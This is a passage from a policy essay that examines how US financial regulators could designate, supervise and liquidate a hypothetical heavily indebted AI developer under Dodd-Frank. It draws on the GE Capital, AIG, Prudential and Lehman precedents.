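Officials have so far treated AI borrowing as a subject for study. In November 2025, the 22 House Democrats asked the Council to form a group of financial and technical experts, map who was exposed to AI assets, and report back within 90 days. That month, Federal Reserve Vice Chair Philip Jefferson said that losses could grow if AI companies relied more on debt, and that he would watch the trend closely, according to Treasury Today.

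In December 2025 Bessent announced that the Council had created a working group on AI. The group was to look for ways AI could make the financial system more resilient and to monitor risks from the adoption of AI inside and outside finance. This was different from the purpose House members had in mind. The description did not mention AI companies' debts, though "risks", read broadly, could include them.

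The four senators tried to give the group a narrower task. They asked it to open a formal investigation into AI-related debt, and asked the Office of Financial Research to compel data from banks, insurers, private credit funds, real estate investment trusts and other lenders. The Council would then use its existing powers and recommend further steps to regulators and Congress, though they did not ask it to designate any company. The senators wanted confirmation by February 13, 2026.

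At its July 2026 meeting, the Council heard a presentation on the working group and a briefing on four roundtables about AI innovation. The U.S. Treasury mentions no investigation of AI debt in its account of the meeting.

The New York panel came closest to the "too big to fail" question in May, when its members considered whether any of the very large technology companies, such as the big cloud providers, could in time seem too important to fail. The minutes contain no answer. A government that would rescue a big cloud provider might still let an independent AI developer fail if it loses money and owns few of its data centers.

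Concern has risen quickly since then. In the Federal Reserve's surveys of people who work in financial markets, 30 percent named AI as a risk to financial stability in the autumn of 2025 (WICPA, *Fed survey*, 2025), 50 percent did the following spring, and 87 percent did by October 2026. The last survey had only 23 participants, so 87 percent means 20 people. Some of them worried about cyberattacks or high share prices, which are separate problems from a developer's debts. Kevin Warsh, the Federal Reserve's chairman, said in November that its staff had begun to model scenarios ranging from an AI-driven boom to a disappointment.

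The Office of Financial Research could collect much of the missing evidence from the industry's lenders. For each large data center loan, it could ask whose rent or computing contract is supposed to repay the debt, who guaranteed it, and what the lender assumed the chips would be worth. Sorting the loans by tenant would show how much debt depends on each developer. Officials would have a weak case for designating Developer X if $150 billion depended on it and $2 trillion on other tenants, but they would have the beginning of a designation record if the figures were closer to equal.

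## What designation would require of an AI developer

Any limits that designation puts on a company's borrowing or activities come from the standards that the Federal Reserve sets afterwards. Suppose Congress had removed the 85 percent test and the Council had designated Developer X, which has $200 billion of assets, owes lenders $50 billion and pays $40 billion a year for data centers. The Federal Reserve would probably start from its rules for large banks. Some of those rules would hardly affect Developer X, because banks fund themselves mostly with deposits and other debt, while Developer X relies on shareholders and has promised to buy computing for years ahead.

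### Capital, liquidity and stress tests

Section 165 of the Act requires standards for capital, liquidity, risk management, stress tests, exposure to any one company and planning for failure. The Federal Reserve may add others and adjust the standards to a company's size, riskiness and business. Its order for GE Capital, published in the Federal Register (2015), shows how it did this for one designated firm.

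Capital rules make a bank fund part of its assets with shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before they reach lenders. GE Capital needed common equity of at least 4.5 percent of its risk-weighted assets, and 7 percent to pay dividends and certain bonuses freely. Chips and buildings count at full value, so Developer X would need $14 billion of common equity to reach 7 percent. If it had no liabilities besides its $50 billion of debt, it would have $150 billion of equity.

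Developer X could pass this test easily and still be close to failure. A five-year contract at $40 billion a year commits it to $200 billion of payments, four times its debt, but the capital rules do not treat payments for future computing as debt. The Act lets the Federal Reserve substitute equally strict controls where ordinary capital rules do not suit a company. The Federal Reserve could, for example, require Developer X to hold $20 billion in cash, enough to cover six months of data center payments.

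The liquidity rule has a similar weakness. It made GE Capital hold enough cash-like assets to survive 30 days of stress. For a bank, the main danger in those 30 days is that depositors and short-term lenders want their money back. The rule leaves out operating costs such as rent, salaries and electricity, which make up most of an AI developer's spending.

Suppose the Federal Reserve added those costs, and Developer X spent $84 billion a year and earned $60 billion. It would use about $2 billion of cash in 30 days, so it could pass by holding $2 billion of Treasury bills. It would need $24 billion to get through a year without new money from investors.

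Stress tests would be more useful because the Federal Reserve can choose the scenario. Banks estimate their losses in a hypothetical recession, and Developer X could do the same for a scenario in which a rival undercuts its prices just as investors stop funding it. If its revenue fell by a third and its costs stayed the same, its annual shortfall would grow from $24 billion to $44 billion.

| Other standard | Purpose at a bank | Effect on Developer X |
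|---|---|---|
| Exposure to one company, capped at 25 percent of capital | Limits the loss if one borrower or trading partner fails | Caps its stake in a supplier and any credit it gives that supplier at $37.5 billion, but ignores how much it depends on the supplier's chips |
| Risk committee of the board | Makes directors oversee lending and trading risks | Could make directors review large computing contracts |
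| Limit on short-term debt (optional) | Makes a run by lenders less likely | Little, unless it borrows heavily for short periods |
| Debt of no more than 15 times equity, if the Council finds a "grave threat" | Stops a heavily indebted bank from borrowing more | Would let it owe $2.25 trillion |

The risk committee would be the easiest of these to adapt, although ownership can complicate it, as it did for GE Capital. The Federal Reserve first wanted GE Capital to have at least two directors who did not sit on General Electric's board. General Electric's independent directors objected that such directors would still owe a legal duty to General Electric as GE Capital's only shareholder, and the Federal Reserve dropped the requirement. An AI developer owned by a larger technology company could raise the same objection.

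### Acting before the company fails

Managers of a weakening company often put off hard decisions, hoping it will recover. Section 166 requires the Federal Reserve to write "early remediation" rules that become stricter as a company's condition worsens. At first the rules would limit dividends, acquisitions and growth. Later the company would have to raise capital, and might have to sell assets or replace its managers. The section does not authorize government funding for the company.

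Limits on dividends would have little effect on a developer that pays none, but limits on growth could stop Developer X from committing to another data center while it was short of cash. The Federal Reserve would need to base these limits on how many months of cash the company had left, since its capital ratio could look healthy until very late. The limits could also do harm. Investors fund AI developers because they expect them to grow, and might withhold money Developer X needed if they learned that its growth was restricted.

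Under Section 121, the Federal Reserve can go further if it finds that a designated company poses a "grave threat" to US financial stability and two-thirds of the Council agrees. It can then block mergers, restrict financial products, and set conditions on an activity or end it. If those steps are not enough, it can order the company to sell assets. The same power covers banks with more than $250 billion in assets. Regulators had never used it as of November 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service.

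The Federal Reserve might close a trading business at a bank, while at Developer X it might stop new data center contracts or restrict an AI agent that moves bank customers' money. The word "activities" is broad enough to include training a model, but the Federal Reserve would have to show a threat to financial stability, so showing that a model helped people build weapons would not be enough. A finding of grave threat could also frighten away lenders and investors, causing the failure that officials wanted to prevent.

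### A living will for Developer X

A designated company's living will cannot rely on special government support. If the Federal Reserve and the FDIC jointly find that the plan is not credible and the company does not fix it, they can impose stricter rules and eventually force the company to sell businesses.

A bank's plan starts with its critical operations, such as processing payments. Developer X would list the services that financial firms could not replace quickly, such as checking payments for fraud, and say how long it would keep each one running. Six months might give most banks time to test another model. Training new models would not be on the list, so the company could stop training on the first day to save money.

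The plan must also describe the company's legal entities, because a large group does not go through bankruptcy as a single unit. When the Financial Stability Oversight Council released AIG from designation, it explained that if the company failed, the parent would go to bankruptcy court and the US insurers to state courts, while other procedures would cover the brokers and the savings bank. Developer X has no insurers or banks, but one subsidiary might own its models, another might sign customer contracts and a third might rent the data centers. A buyer would need all three to keep the service running, so the plan should show how to sell them together.

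Banks also plan for shared services, meaning the staff, software and offices that several parts of the group use. Developer X's most important shared service would be computing. US bankruptcy law generally stops a supplier from cancelling a contract just because its customer has filed for bankruptcy. But the supplier can insist on payment for what it provides after the filing, and Developer X would have to pay its overdue bills before it could transfer the contract to a buyer. The law may also be hard to enforce against a foreign supplier. Developer X could reduce these problems by negotiating contracts that expressly allow a transfer and continue as long as someone pays.

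Key staff could leave within days, because rivals would want to hire them. The plan should name the people who keep the service running and secure, and set out bonuses for staying. Developer X would need to arrange the bonuses in advance, since bankruptcy law tightly restricts such payments to senior executives.

A model's weights, the numbers set during training, have no close equivalent at a bank. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. Creditors might raise the most money by selling copies to several buyers, while security officials might want to limit who gets one. The plan should therefore specify where every copy is, who controls access, and who would pay the security staff during the bankruptcy. It should also identify buyers that could legally take the weights and protect them.

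All of this needs cash. Suppose Developer X could serve its existing customers for $4 billion a month once it stopped training. If its monthly revenue fell by a third from the normal $5 billion, it would be short by about $0.7 billion a month, or $4 billion over six months. If nervous suppliers also demanded a month's payment in advance, it would need about $8 billion in total.

The directors would act when the company reached triggers set in the plan. If Developer X normally used $2 billion of cash a month, a trigger at $14 billion would leave three months to prepare before its cash fell to $8 billion and it had to file for bankruptcy. Directors would find this hard to accept, because a new investor might still rescue the company. But if they waited until the cash was gone, nobody could carry out the rest of the plan.

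Zhang doubts that writing living wills does much to improve how large banks are run, and regulators did not rely on Silicon Valley Bank's plan in 2023. An AI developer might learn more from writing its first plan than a bank learns from its latest revision, especially if nobody had yet checked which contracts a buyer could take over. The plan would soon be outdated, though, if the company kept changing models and data centers.

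### What happened to GE Capital, AIG and Prudential

The Federal Reserve finalized enhanced standards for only one of the designated firms, GE Capital, in a July 2015 order. The order's capital and liquidity requirements took effect in January 2016. Most of its other requirements, including stress tests and limits on dealings with General Electric, would have started in 2018, but the Council released the company from designation in June 2016. The Congressional Research Service writes that the Federal Reserve never finalized enhanced standards for the designated firms, but that is true only of the insurers.

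The Federal Reserve published proposals for insurers in 2016 but had not finalized them when the Council released AIG in September 2017. In the meantime, all three companies were under Federal Reserve supervision and had to write living wills.

| Company | Total assets | Standards finalized for the company | Main reasons for its release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Capital | $549 billion in 2012, $265 billion by early 2016 | Capital and liquidity in force, others deferred to 2018 | It sold businesses and borrowed much less for short periods |
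| AIG | $549 billion in 2012, $498 billion in 2016 | None | It had less debt and fewer derivatives, and the Council lowered its estimate of forced sales |
| Prudential | Up 17 percent, to $832 billion | None | The Council lowered its estimate of forced sales |

GE Capital is the best evidence that designation works. The company sold assets and cut its short-term funding, and the Financial Stability Oversight Council (2016) reported that no money market fund held its short-term debt by the end of 2015. Its failure could therefore no longer start the kind of run on those funds that followed Lehman's.

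General Electric gave four business reasons for the sales, including good prices and a harder market for lenders without deposits. It did not list designation among them, but in early 2015 GE Capital began discussing its plans with Council staff, including how the plans might reduce the risk it posed, and said it would seek release from designation. Designation probably gave General Electric another reason to make sales that already suited it.

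AIG's record is weaker evidence because its assets had shrunk from $1,048 billion in 2007 to $549 billion in 2012, before the Financial Stability Oversight Council designated it. Richard Cordray, who voted against releasing AIG, wrote in the Council's collected statements that the company had become smaller because its business model "blew up", while GE Capital had shrunk deliberately. Martin Gruenberg, then the FDIC's chairman, objected that AIG's customers could still withdraw large sums quickly. The Council voted six to three to release AIG, with one member recused, according to its minutes. That met the two-thirds requirement only because the recused member was not counted.

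Prudential grew after its designation. Its derivatives rose by 37 percent and its repurchase agreements, a form of short-term borrowing, by 45 percent, according to Kress's *The Last SIFI* (SIFI stands for "systemically important financial institution", the usual name for a designated firm). Kress argues that the Financial Stability Oversight Council broke its own procedures by revising its original judgment when the company had not become safer. The Council (2018) replied in effect that its new analysis was better. It found that Prudential had less debt relative to its capital and more assets it could sell easily, so forced sales would do less damage. The Council voted unanimously to release Prudential from designation, according to National Law Review's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Rescinds Last Nonbank SIFI Designation*.

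Steven Mnuchin, who chaired the Council when it released both insurers, said in 2019 that designation had "encouraged all these companies to de-risk", but that claim is hard to defend for Prudential, given its figures.

Critics say designation is costly and has no proven benefit. Prudential put its extra compliance costs at $135 million a year, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Federal Reserve never clearly explained why bank-style standards would help firms like Prudential. But no one can judge from the insurers' record whether the standards work, because the Federal Reserve never applied them to insurers.

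The Federal Reserve took two years to finalize standards for GE Capital, even though it considered the company's business very similar to a large bank's. An AI developer might wait just as long for its rules, and in that time Developer X could replace its main model and commit to many more data centers.

Developer X would also find it harder to shrink the way GE Capital did. GE Capital could spin off its consumer lending business, which had $87 billion of assets, but Developer X could not split a general-purpose model in the same way. It could reduce the risk by selling more shares and repaying its lenders. But it could also shift borrowing to the companies that own its data centers, so the Council should count that debt too before ending the designation.

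General Electric had guaranteed or taken over most of GE Capital's debt, and the Council treated this as a large reduction in risk unless both companies were in trouble at once. A large cloud company could do the same for an AI developer it owned. This would help if the owner had other profitable businesses, but much less if the owner's finances depended on AI.

### Whether the label promises a rescue

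Some critics think designation could make a company more dangerous. Harrington (2013) warned that designating life insurers could expand "too big to fail" in the long run, because lenders who expect a rescue have less reason to watch what a company does. An article on the CLS Blue Sky Blog noted that the implied guarantee of a rescue could lower borrowing costs. Dinwoodie (2024) told a House subcommittee in a written statement that designation could burden a company or give it an advantage over competitors.

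Investors in MetLife and AIG seem to have regarded designation as a net burden. Naubert and Tesar (2019), in *The Value of Systemic Unimportance*, found that MetLife's shares rose abnormally on the day the court overturned its designation. The shares should have fallen if investors valued the implied guarantee more than they disliked the rules. AIG's shares also rose, although AIG was still designated, perhaps because investors now expected its designation to be lifted too.

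Zanghieri (2015), a researcher at the insurer Generali, found signs of both effects. He studied insurers that international regulators were about to put on a list of systemically important companies. Their shares rose at first, as they would if investors expected rescues, and the shares of insurers with more debt rose more. The shares fell substantially after regulators disclosed how they would calculate the extra capital these insurers had to hold.

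Share prices are only an indirect test, because a rescue mainly protects lenders. AIG's lenders avoided losses in 2008, while its shareholders gave up most of the company. A better test would compare the interest rates that designated companies and similar undesignated ones paid, before and after each designation and release. Without that comparison, the evidence suggests only that the rules cost shareholders more than the guarantee was worth to them, not that lenders ignored it.

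The objection is stronger for Developer X than it was for the insurers. At the companies Zanghieri studied, extra capital requirements seem to have outweighed the hope of rescue, but Developer X already has far more capital than the bank rules require. If compliance cost it $135 million a year, as it did Prudential, a 0.27-percentage-point drop in the interest rate on its $50 billion of debt would cover the expense. A strict cash requirement would cost Developer X more and make it less likely to need a rescue.

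## How an orderly liquidation starts and runs

If a company with a living will begins to fail and officials think bankruptcy would spread the damage, they can use Title II instead. They can start the procedure within a few days, and the company has about 24 hours to contest it in court. The FDIC can then sell the business, cancel contracts and borrow from the Treasury with little interference from judges.

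### The votes and the findings

Two agencies and the Treasury Secretary must agree before an orderly liquidation can start. The FDIC's *Overview of Resolution Under Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act* (2024) calls this the "three keys" process. For most companies, two-thirds of the Federal Reserve Board and two-thirds of the FDIC's board must recommend the liquidation in writing. The Securities and Exchange Commission replaces the FDIC if the company is mainly a securities broker, and the director of the Federal Insurance Office replaces it if the company is mainly an insurer. An AI developer would come under the general rule.

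The agencies must explain why bankruptcy is unsuitable and whether a private buyer or lender could prevent the default. The Secretary then consults the President and decides whether the company meets the seven conditions in the U.S. Code's *Systemic risk determination*.

| What the Secretary must find | How it would apply to Developer X |
|---|---|
| The company is in default or in danger of default | Likely once it runs short of cash |
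| Its failure and ordinary bankruptcy would seriously harm US financial stability | Depends mostly on the lenders behind its data centers |
| No viable private alternative could prevent the default | Hard to show if a large cloud company offers to buy it |
| The effect on creditors, shareholders and others is appropriate, given the benefit to financial stability | A matter of judgment |
| Title II would avoid or reduce the harm, considering the cost to the Treasury and the risk of encouraging reckless lending | Doubtful if the whole AI market is falling |
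| A regulator has ordered the company to convert any debt covered by such an order | Probably nothing to convert |
| The company is a financial company | No, because only 5 percent of its revenue is financial |

The Secretary "shall" act if all seven conditions are met, but several of them leave so much to judgment that a reluctant Secretary could easily decline.

Officials can also wait to see how a bankruptcy goes. A company already in bankruptcy counts as in default. Appointing the FDIC would end the bankruptcy case, but the court's earlier orders would stand.

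### Twenty-four hours in court

If the company's directors agree to the takeover, the Secretary appoints the FDIC as receiver without going to court. The directors have a reason to agree, because the Act protects them from shareholder and creditor lawsuits over consent given in good faith.

If the directors refuse, the Secretary petitions the federal district court in Washington, D.C. Section 202 of the Act keeps the petition and the hearing secret so that lenders do not learn of them and withdraw their funding. Anyone who recklessly reveals the case faces a fine of up to $250,000, up to five years in prison, or both.

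If the judge does not rule on the Secretary's petition within 24 hours, it is granted automatically. A judge who rejects the petition must give reasons and let the Secretary correct and refile it at once. The company can appeal within 30 days of losing, but no court may pause the liquidation during the appeal.

The judge may consider only whether the Secretary was arbitrary and capricious in finding that the company was a financial company and that it was in default or in danger of default. The judge may not review whether the company's failure would threaten financial stability. The Council lost the MetLife case largely because it had not shown how the damage from MetLife's failure would spread, so a decision to supervise a company can get closer court review than a decision to take it over.

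Developer X could win by arguing that it is not a financial company. The definition requires 85 percent of revenue to be financial, which would be $51 billion of Developer X's $60 billion, and it has only $3 billion. The Secretary would have to reclassify $48 billion of ordinary AI sales as finance, which a judge could reject even under a deferential standard. Refiling would not help the Secretary, because the accounts would be the same. Developer X's lawyers should still prepare a revenue breakdown well in advance, since the company would lose if the judge did not rule in time.

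This defense has two gaps. One is an earlier designation, which makes a company eligible for Title II whatever its revenue.

The other gap is that if the company's directors consent to the liquidation, no judge checks whether it is a financial company, because only the company may oppose the petition. The Secretary would still be breaking the law by putting Developer X into Title II, but its creditors would struggle to stop the liquidation because the Act bars courts from restraining the receiver and generally limits creditors to money damages.

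According to Zhang, the Senate's first version of the bill would have given judges a larger role by having a panel of three bankruptcy judges, instead of the Treasury Secretary, appoint the receiver.

### Solvent companies

Under the Act, a company is in default or danger of default in any of four situations:

- It has filed for bankruptcy or is likely to do so soon.
- It has suffered or is likely to suffer losses that will use up nearly all its capital, with no reasonable prospect of avoiding this.
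- Its assets are worth less than it owes, or are likely to be.
- It cannot pay its bills in the normal course of business, or is likely to become unable to.

All four conditions concern the company's finances. Suppose hackers used Developer X's model to shut down several banks for a week. The damage to the financial system could be severe, but officials could not use Title II if Developer X could pay its bills and had $150 billion more in assets than debts. They would need a different law to restrict the model or close the company.

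Lawsuits over the attack might later make Developer X eligible, if it seemed likely to owe more than it owned. Until then the company could dispute the claims, and the Act does not treat a claim as unpaid while it is genuinely disputed.

### What the FDIC does first

Suppose from here on that Congress had extended Title II to AI developers and that Developer X had run out of cash. The FDIC would take over the powers of Developer X's shareholders, directors and officers. It could run the company, merge it with another or sell its assets without their approval.

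The FDIC would probably set up a bridge company to keep the service running. It would appoint the bridge company's directors and choose what to move into it, such as the model weights, the customer contracts and enough computing capacity to serve those customers. The bridge company can start without capital, but the debts it takes on cannot exceed the assets it receives. Most of the old debts would stay with the receiver, along with the shareholders' claims.

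These transfers need no one's consent. In bankruptcy, Developer X would have to pay its overdue bills to a computing supplier before it could transfer that supplier's contract to a buyer. Under Title II, the FDIC could move the contract to the bridge company immediately, although a supplier abroad might refuse to cooperate.

The Act requires the FDIC to remove managers responsible for the failure. The FDIC can also recover two years of pay from senior executives and directors who were substantially responsible, or pay from any period in cases of fraud. At an AI developer, the founder who signed the data center contracts may also be the person the best researchers came to work for. The FDIC could keep a chief scientist who had no part in the borrowing, but removing the founder might drive away people a buyer would want.

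A bridge company can last two years, and the FDIC can extend it one year at a time for up to three more. The receivership lasts three years, with up to two more in most cases and longer if lawsuits are unfinished. The FDIC expects the liquidation of one of the largest US banks to take nine months or more. An AI developer could lose many of its customers in that time if rivals released better models.

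The FDIC would therefore want to sell quickly. The Act shortens the usual antitrust waiting period to 15 days unless officials extend it, which matters because the most likely buyers are rival developers and large cloud companies. The FDIC has to encourage competition among bidders, but nothing requires it to reject the highest bidder for already being powerful.

The U.S. Code's *Prohibition on taxpayer funding* (2018) requires the FDIC to liquidate every company it takes over under Title II, but this may not end the company's business. A chapter on Title II published by the Hoover Institution (2012), a research center at Stanford University, predicted that the FDIC would use its discretion to avoid "real liquidation of business operations", as it does with banks. Developer X could cease to exist as a company while its models kept running under new owners.

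### Closing only the parent company

The FDIC plans to use a "single point of entry" strategy for the largest banks. It would take over only the parent company and leave the subsidiaries open, so that depositors and trading partners could keep doing business with them. The parent's shareholders and lenders would bear the losses. Many lenders would receive shares or new debt in the reorganized group in exchange for their claims.

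This works best when the parent does the borrowing and its subsidiaries run the business. Regulators require the largest US banks to use this structure and to keep enough long-term debt at the parent to absorb losses. Developer X has no such requirement. If the company that borrowed the money also signed the customer and data center contracts, the FDIC could not close the borrower and keep the business open, because they would be the same company.

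The law professor Arthur Wilmarth argues that even for banks, the losses imposed on the parent's shareholders and lenders would not provide enough resources. The problem would be worse at a developer that was losing money. Turning $50 billion of Developer X's debt into shares would end the interest and repayments on that debt, but would not bring in cash for electricity or staff.

### Contracts

Lehman's trading partners could cancel their derivatives as soon as it filed for bankruptcy. Under Title II, a failed firm's partners must wait until 5 p.m. on the business day after the FDIC takes over, so a Friday evening takeover would normally give the FDIC until Monday afternoon. If it moves the contracts to a bridge company or a healthy firm before then, the partners can no longer use the failure as grounds to cancel them. The FDIC must move all of the firm's contracts with a given partner or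 none of them, so it cannot move only the profitable ones.

The derivatives rule would do little for Developer X, which has few reasons to trade derivatives on a large scale. The rules for ordinary contracts in section 210 of the Act matter much more. For 90 days, nobody may cancel a contract with the company without the FDIC's consent. The FDIC can also enforce a contract that would otherwise end on insolvency. A cloud supplier would have to keep its servers running, and the FDIC would pay the contract price for the continued service.

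The FDIC can also repudiate, or cancel, contracts that it considers burdensome. The other party can claim its direct losses but not lost profits. A landlord gets the rent due up to the cancellation but nothing for the rest of the lease.

That could save Developer X's creditors a great deal. The company pays $40 billion a year for its data centers. If the contracts were leases and the FDIC cancelled half of them, the bridge company would save $20 billion a year. But the data center owner needs $24 billion a year to repay its own $150 billion of loans. With half its rent gone, it would have at most $20 billion a year left, even if its running costs fell to nothing, and it would default unless it found new tenants quickly.

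Protecting Developer X's creditors could therefore cause larger losses for the data center owner's lenders. The Act requires the FDIC both to get the best price for the failed company's assets and to limit harm to the financial system, and here the two aims conflict. If the FDIC kept paying for half-empty data centers to protect those lenders, Developer X's creditors would recover less.

### Who gets paid

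Secured lenders keep their right to the collateral. If a lender has a claim on chips that no longer cover its loan, it joins the ordinary creditors for the rest. The FDIC pays everyone else in this order:

1. The costs of running the receivership.
2. Money owed to the US government, including the Treasury's loans to the receivership.
3. Wages earned in the last 180 days, up to a limit per employee that was originally $11,725 and rises with inflation.
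4. Recent contributions owed to employee benefit plans.
5. Ordinary creditors, such as bondholders and suppliers.
6. Creditors who agreed to be paid after the ordinary ones.
7. Pay owed to senior executives and directors.
8. Shareholders.

Each creditor must receive at least as much as it would in a chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a trustee closes the business and sells what it owns. For an AI developer that minimum could be low, because the trustee would be selling used chips and a model that nobody was maintaining. The FDIC would also have to estimate what creditors would have received from a sale that never took place. It would have 180 days to decide a creditor's claim, and a creditor who disagreed with the decision could then sue.

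The FDIC may pay some creditors more than others of the same rank if this keeps essential operations going or raises the value of the assets. For example, it could pay an electricity company in full while bondholders got 40 cents on the dollar. The bondholders may benefit if the power stays on, but they have no vote on these payments.

### Borrowing to keep Developer X running

The FDIC can borrow from the Treasury through the Orderly Liquidation Fund once the Secretary has accepted its liquidation plan. For the first 30 days, it can borrow up to 10 percent of the company's total assets on its latest accounts. Developer X has $200 billion in assets, so the FDIC could borrow up to $20 billion in that period.

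After 30 days, or sooner if the FDIC has finished valuing the company, the FDIC's borrowing limit becomes 90 percent of the fair value of the assets available for repayment. Suppose a buyer would pay $50 billion for everything, because chip prices have fallen and customers are leaving. If all those assets were available, the limit would be $45 billion. If $30 billion had to go to secured lenders, the limit would be 90 percent of the remaining $20 billion, or $18 billion. The FDIC would already have borrowed more than that, so it could not borrow any more.

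Whether borrowing helps creditors depends on how much it adds to the sale price. Suppose Developer X owes $50 billion to unsecured lenders and, in its last year, borrowed another $30 billion secured by its chips. The table leaves out interest, unpaid running costs and any claims from the data center owner.

| What the FDIC does | Sale price | To secured lenders | To the Treasury | Left for unsecured lenders | Per dollar owed |
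|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sells at once | $50 billion | $30 billion | None | $20 billion | 40 cents |
| Borrows $20 billion, sells later | $70 billion | $30 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion | 40 cents |
| Borrows $20 billion, sells later | $80 billion | $30 billion | $20 billion | $30 billion | 60 cents |
| Borrows $20 billion, sells later | $60 billion | $30 billion | $20 billion | $10 billion | 20 cents, before any top-up |

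Borrowing $20 billion helps the unsecured lenders only if it lifts the price above $70 billion. The FDIC might do better by borrowing less. If Developer X stopped training new models, it could serve its existing customers for six months with about $8 billion of extra cash, and the price would only have to exceed $58 billion. But a buyer might pay much less for a developer whose next model was six months late. The FDIC would have to decide whether to spend another $12 billion on training, and its experience with banks would be little help.

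The result also depends on who else has a claim. If the data center owner had a valid claim for $40 billion, an immediate sale would leave $20 billion to cover $90 billion of unsecured debts, or 22 cents on the dollar. Even at $80 billion, unsecured creditors would get only 33 cents.

### Who pays a shortfall

In the table's last row, the unsecured lenders get 20 cents on the dollar. If a chapter 7 sale would have paid them 40 cents, the Act entitles them to the difference, $10 billion. The receivership would then have $60 billion to cover $70 billion of payments: $30 billion to secured lenders, $20 billion to unsecured lenders and $20 billion to the Treasury.

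The FDIC normally has five years to repay the Treasury, with interest above the government's own borrowing rate. If the company's assets don't cover the debt, the FDIC must first recover money from creditors who received more than their share, except where the extra payment kept essential operations going. It then charges bank holding companies and other financial companies with at least $50 billion of assets, as well as any designated nonbank company. Larger and riskier firms pay at a higher rate.

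The banking and insurance industries would therefore cover most of the $10 billion. Chipmakers, cloud companies and rival AI developers would owe nothing unless they were also financial companies, even if they had earned billions from Developer X. A bank that had refused to lend to AI companies might still have to contribute. The FDIC can charge more to firms that benefited from the liquidation, which would shift some of the cost to banks with large AI loans.

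Taxpayers are not supposed to bear any loss, but the Treasury would be lending to a failed company and waiting years for its money. With the Secretary's approval, the FDIC can extend the five-year repayment deadline if charging banks sooner would seriously harm the financial system, and it might well need to do so after a crash in AI lending.

### The Lehman estimate

The fullest defense of Title II is the FDIC's estimate of what it could have done for Lehman Brothers. In *The Orderly Liquidation of Lehman Brothers Holdings Inc. under the Dodd-Frank Act*, the FDIC (2011) concluded that if it had had its new powers in 2008, ordinary creditors could have recovered 97 cents on the dollar, compared with the 21 cents then forecast in the bankruptcy, as HousingWire reported.

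Several potential buyers had looked at Lehman in its last months. Bank of America would not take about $65 billion of Lehman's property loans and private investments without government protection against losses. Barclays, a British bank, rejected $52 billion of similar assets and then could not get approval from UK regulators in time. The FDIC argued that it could have sold Lehman's healthy business quickly and kept the bad assets in the receivership.

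Lehman had about $20 billion of equity and $15 billion of lower-ranking debt to absorb losses before its other creditors, who were owed about $175 billion. The estimated recovery of 97 cents on the dollar means those creditors would have lost about $5 billion, which implies total losses of about $40 billion. If $70 billion of assets had turned out to be worthless, the creditors would have lost $35 billion and recovered 80 cents on the dollar.

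Even that is far more than 21 cents. Most of the gap comes from assuming that Lehman's other assets would have kept their value in a quick and orderly sale. The Hoover Institution's chapter was written to identify "numerous overoptimistic assumptions" in the FDIC's account, and this one is questionable because the markets for those assets were already falling.

The 21-cent figure was also a forecast. Lehman's administrators kept selling assets for more than a decade, and holders of its senior bonds eventually received more than 40 cents on the dollar. The FDIC's method might still have been better, because it would have paid creditors much sooner, but its advantage was smaller than the comparison with 21 cents suggests.

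Faster payment could have mattered a great deal to the Reserve Primary Fund, a $62 billion money market fund that held $785 million of Lehman's debt. A loss of 3 cents on the dollar would have cost the fund about $24 million, too little to push its share price noticeably below one dollar. Recovering only 21 cents on the dollar would have cost it about $620 million, or 1 percent of its assets, which was enough to push the price below that level. Investors asked for about $40 billion back in two days, and they withdrew about $310 billion from money market funds as a whole that week. To prevent such a run, the FDIC would have had to convince investors almost immediately that they would recover nearly everything.

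Developer X would be harder to value than Lehman. A buyer can compare a property loan with thousands of others, but the price of an AI developer depends on whether its staff stay and how good its next model is. The FDIC would probably find a buyer if Developer X had failed through bad management while its rivals were doing well. But if the whole industry were in trouble, the companies best able to run its models might be short of money too.

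### Why officials passed over Title II in 2023

According to the ABA Banking Journal (2024), Martin Gruenberg, then the FDIC's chairman, admitted that people would keep doubting whether the agency could carry out an orderly liquidation of one of the largest US banks until it had done one.

According to Zhang, officials passed over Title II after the run on Silicon Valley Bank because it deals with one firm at a time, so it cannot calm a general panic, and because they did not want to try a new procedure in a crisis. His best example of that reluctance is Credit Suisse, a large Swiss bank that had performed badly for more than a decade. Swiss regulators had a plan to close it in an orderly way, but they chose a bailout in March 2023.

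Silicon Valley Bank is a weaker example. The FDIC had separate powers to close insured banks, so Title II could have applied only to the bank's parent company, which went into ordinary bankruptcy. Regulators abandoned the planned approach to the bank's failure, but that is little evidence of whether they would use Title II on a large company that was not a bank.

Zhang wants Congress to extend the system to firms that are "almost too big to fail", so that officials can practice on companies whose collapse would not cause a panic. This makes sense as training, but bankruptcy handles many such failures adequately, and each use of Title II could cost other financial firms money.

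If the first use of Title II involved AI at all, Lender Y would be a better candidate than Developer X. Lender Y is already a financial company, and the FDIC knows how to value and sell loans. The FDIC could sell Lender Y's loans gradually, so that other lenders would not have to mark down their own. But if Lender Y failed because AI loans were losing value everywhere, its competitors would face the same run, and the FDIC would have to deal with a general panic, which Title II was not designed to handle.

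### The constitutional challenge

In 2012 the State National Bank of Big Spring, a small Texas bank, sued to overturn parts of Dodd-Frank. A group of states joined the case to challenge Title II. Their pension funds held the debt of large financial companies, and the states objected that the FDIC could now pay the funds less than other creditors of the same rank.

The *Statutory Addendum* (2014) to the states' appeal reproduces the bankruptcy rules on dividing a company's property next to the Title II provisions. A bankruptcy plan must generally treat all claims in the same class alike, while Title II lets the FDIC treat them differently. The states also argued that they were denied due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure before the government takes property, because the 24-hour case is secret, creditors get no notice, and most of the Secretary's findings cannot be reviewed.

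The courts never decided whether the states were right. A district judge dismissed their challenge in 2013 and an appeals court agreed in 2015, because nobody had used Title II and any harm to the states was speculative. The first test would therefore come during a liquidation, when the FDIC might already have sold the company.

The government's best answer is that regulators have long closed banks without first holding a hearing, because warning the owners could start a run. Courts have accepted this where the owners can object afterwards. The argument is weaker under Title II because even on appeal the company can contest only the same two findings. Banks also agree to close supervision when they take a charter. An AI developer has not agreed to this, so it would have a stronger complaint than a bank if Congress extended Title II to cover it.

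Title II entitles creditors to at least what they would have received in a chapter 7 bankruptcy liquidation, which helps the government's case. But many companies instead reorganize under chapter 11, keeping the business open while they settle their debts. Creditors may recover much more that way, and Title II does not guarantee them that larger amount.

### Changing bankruptcy instead

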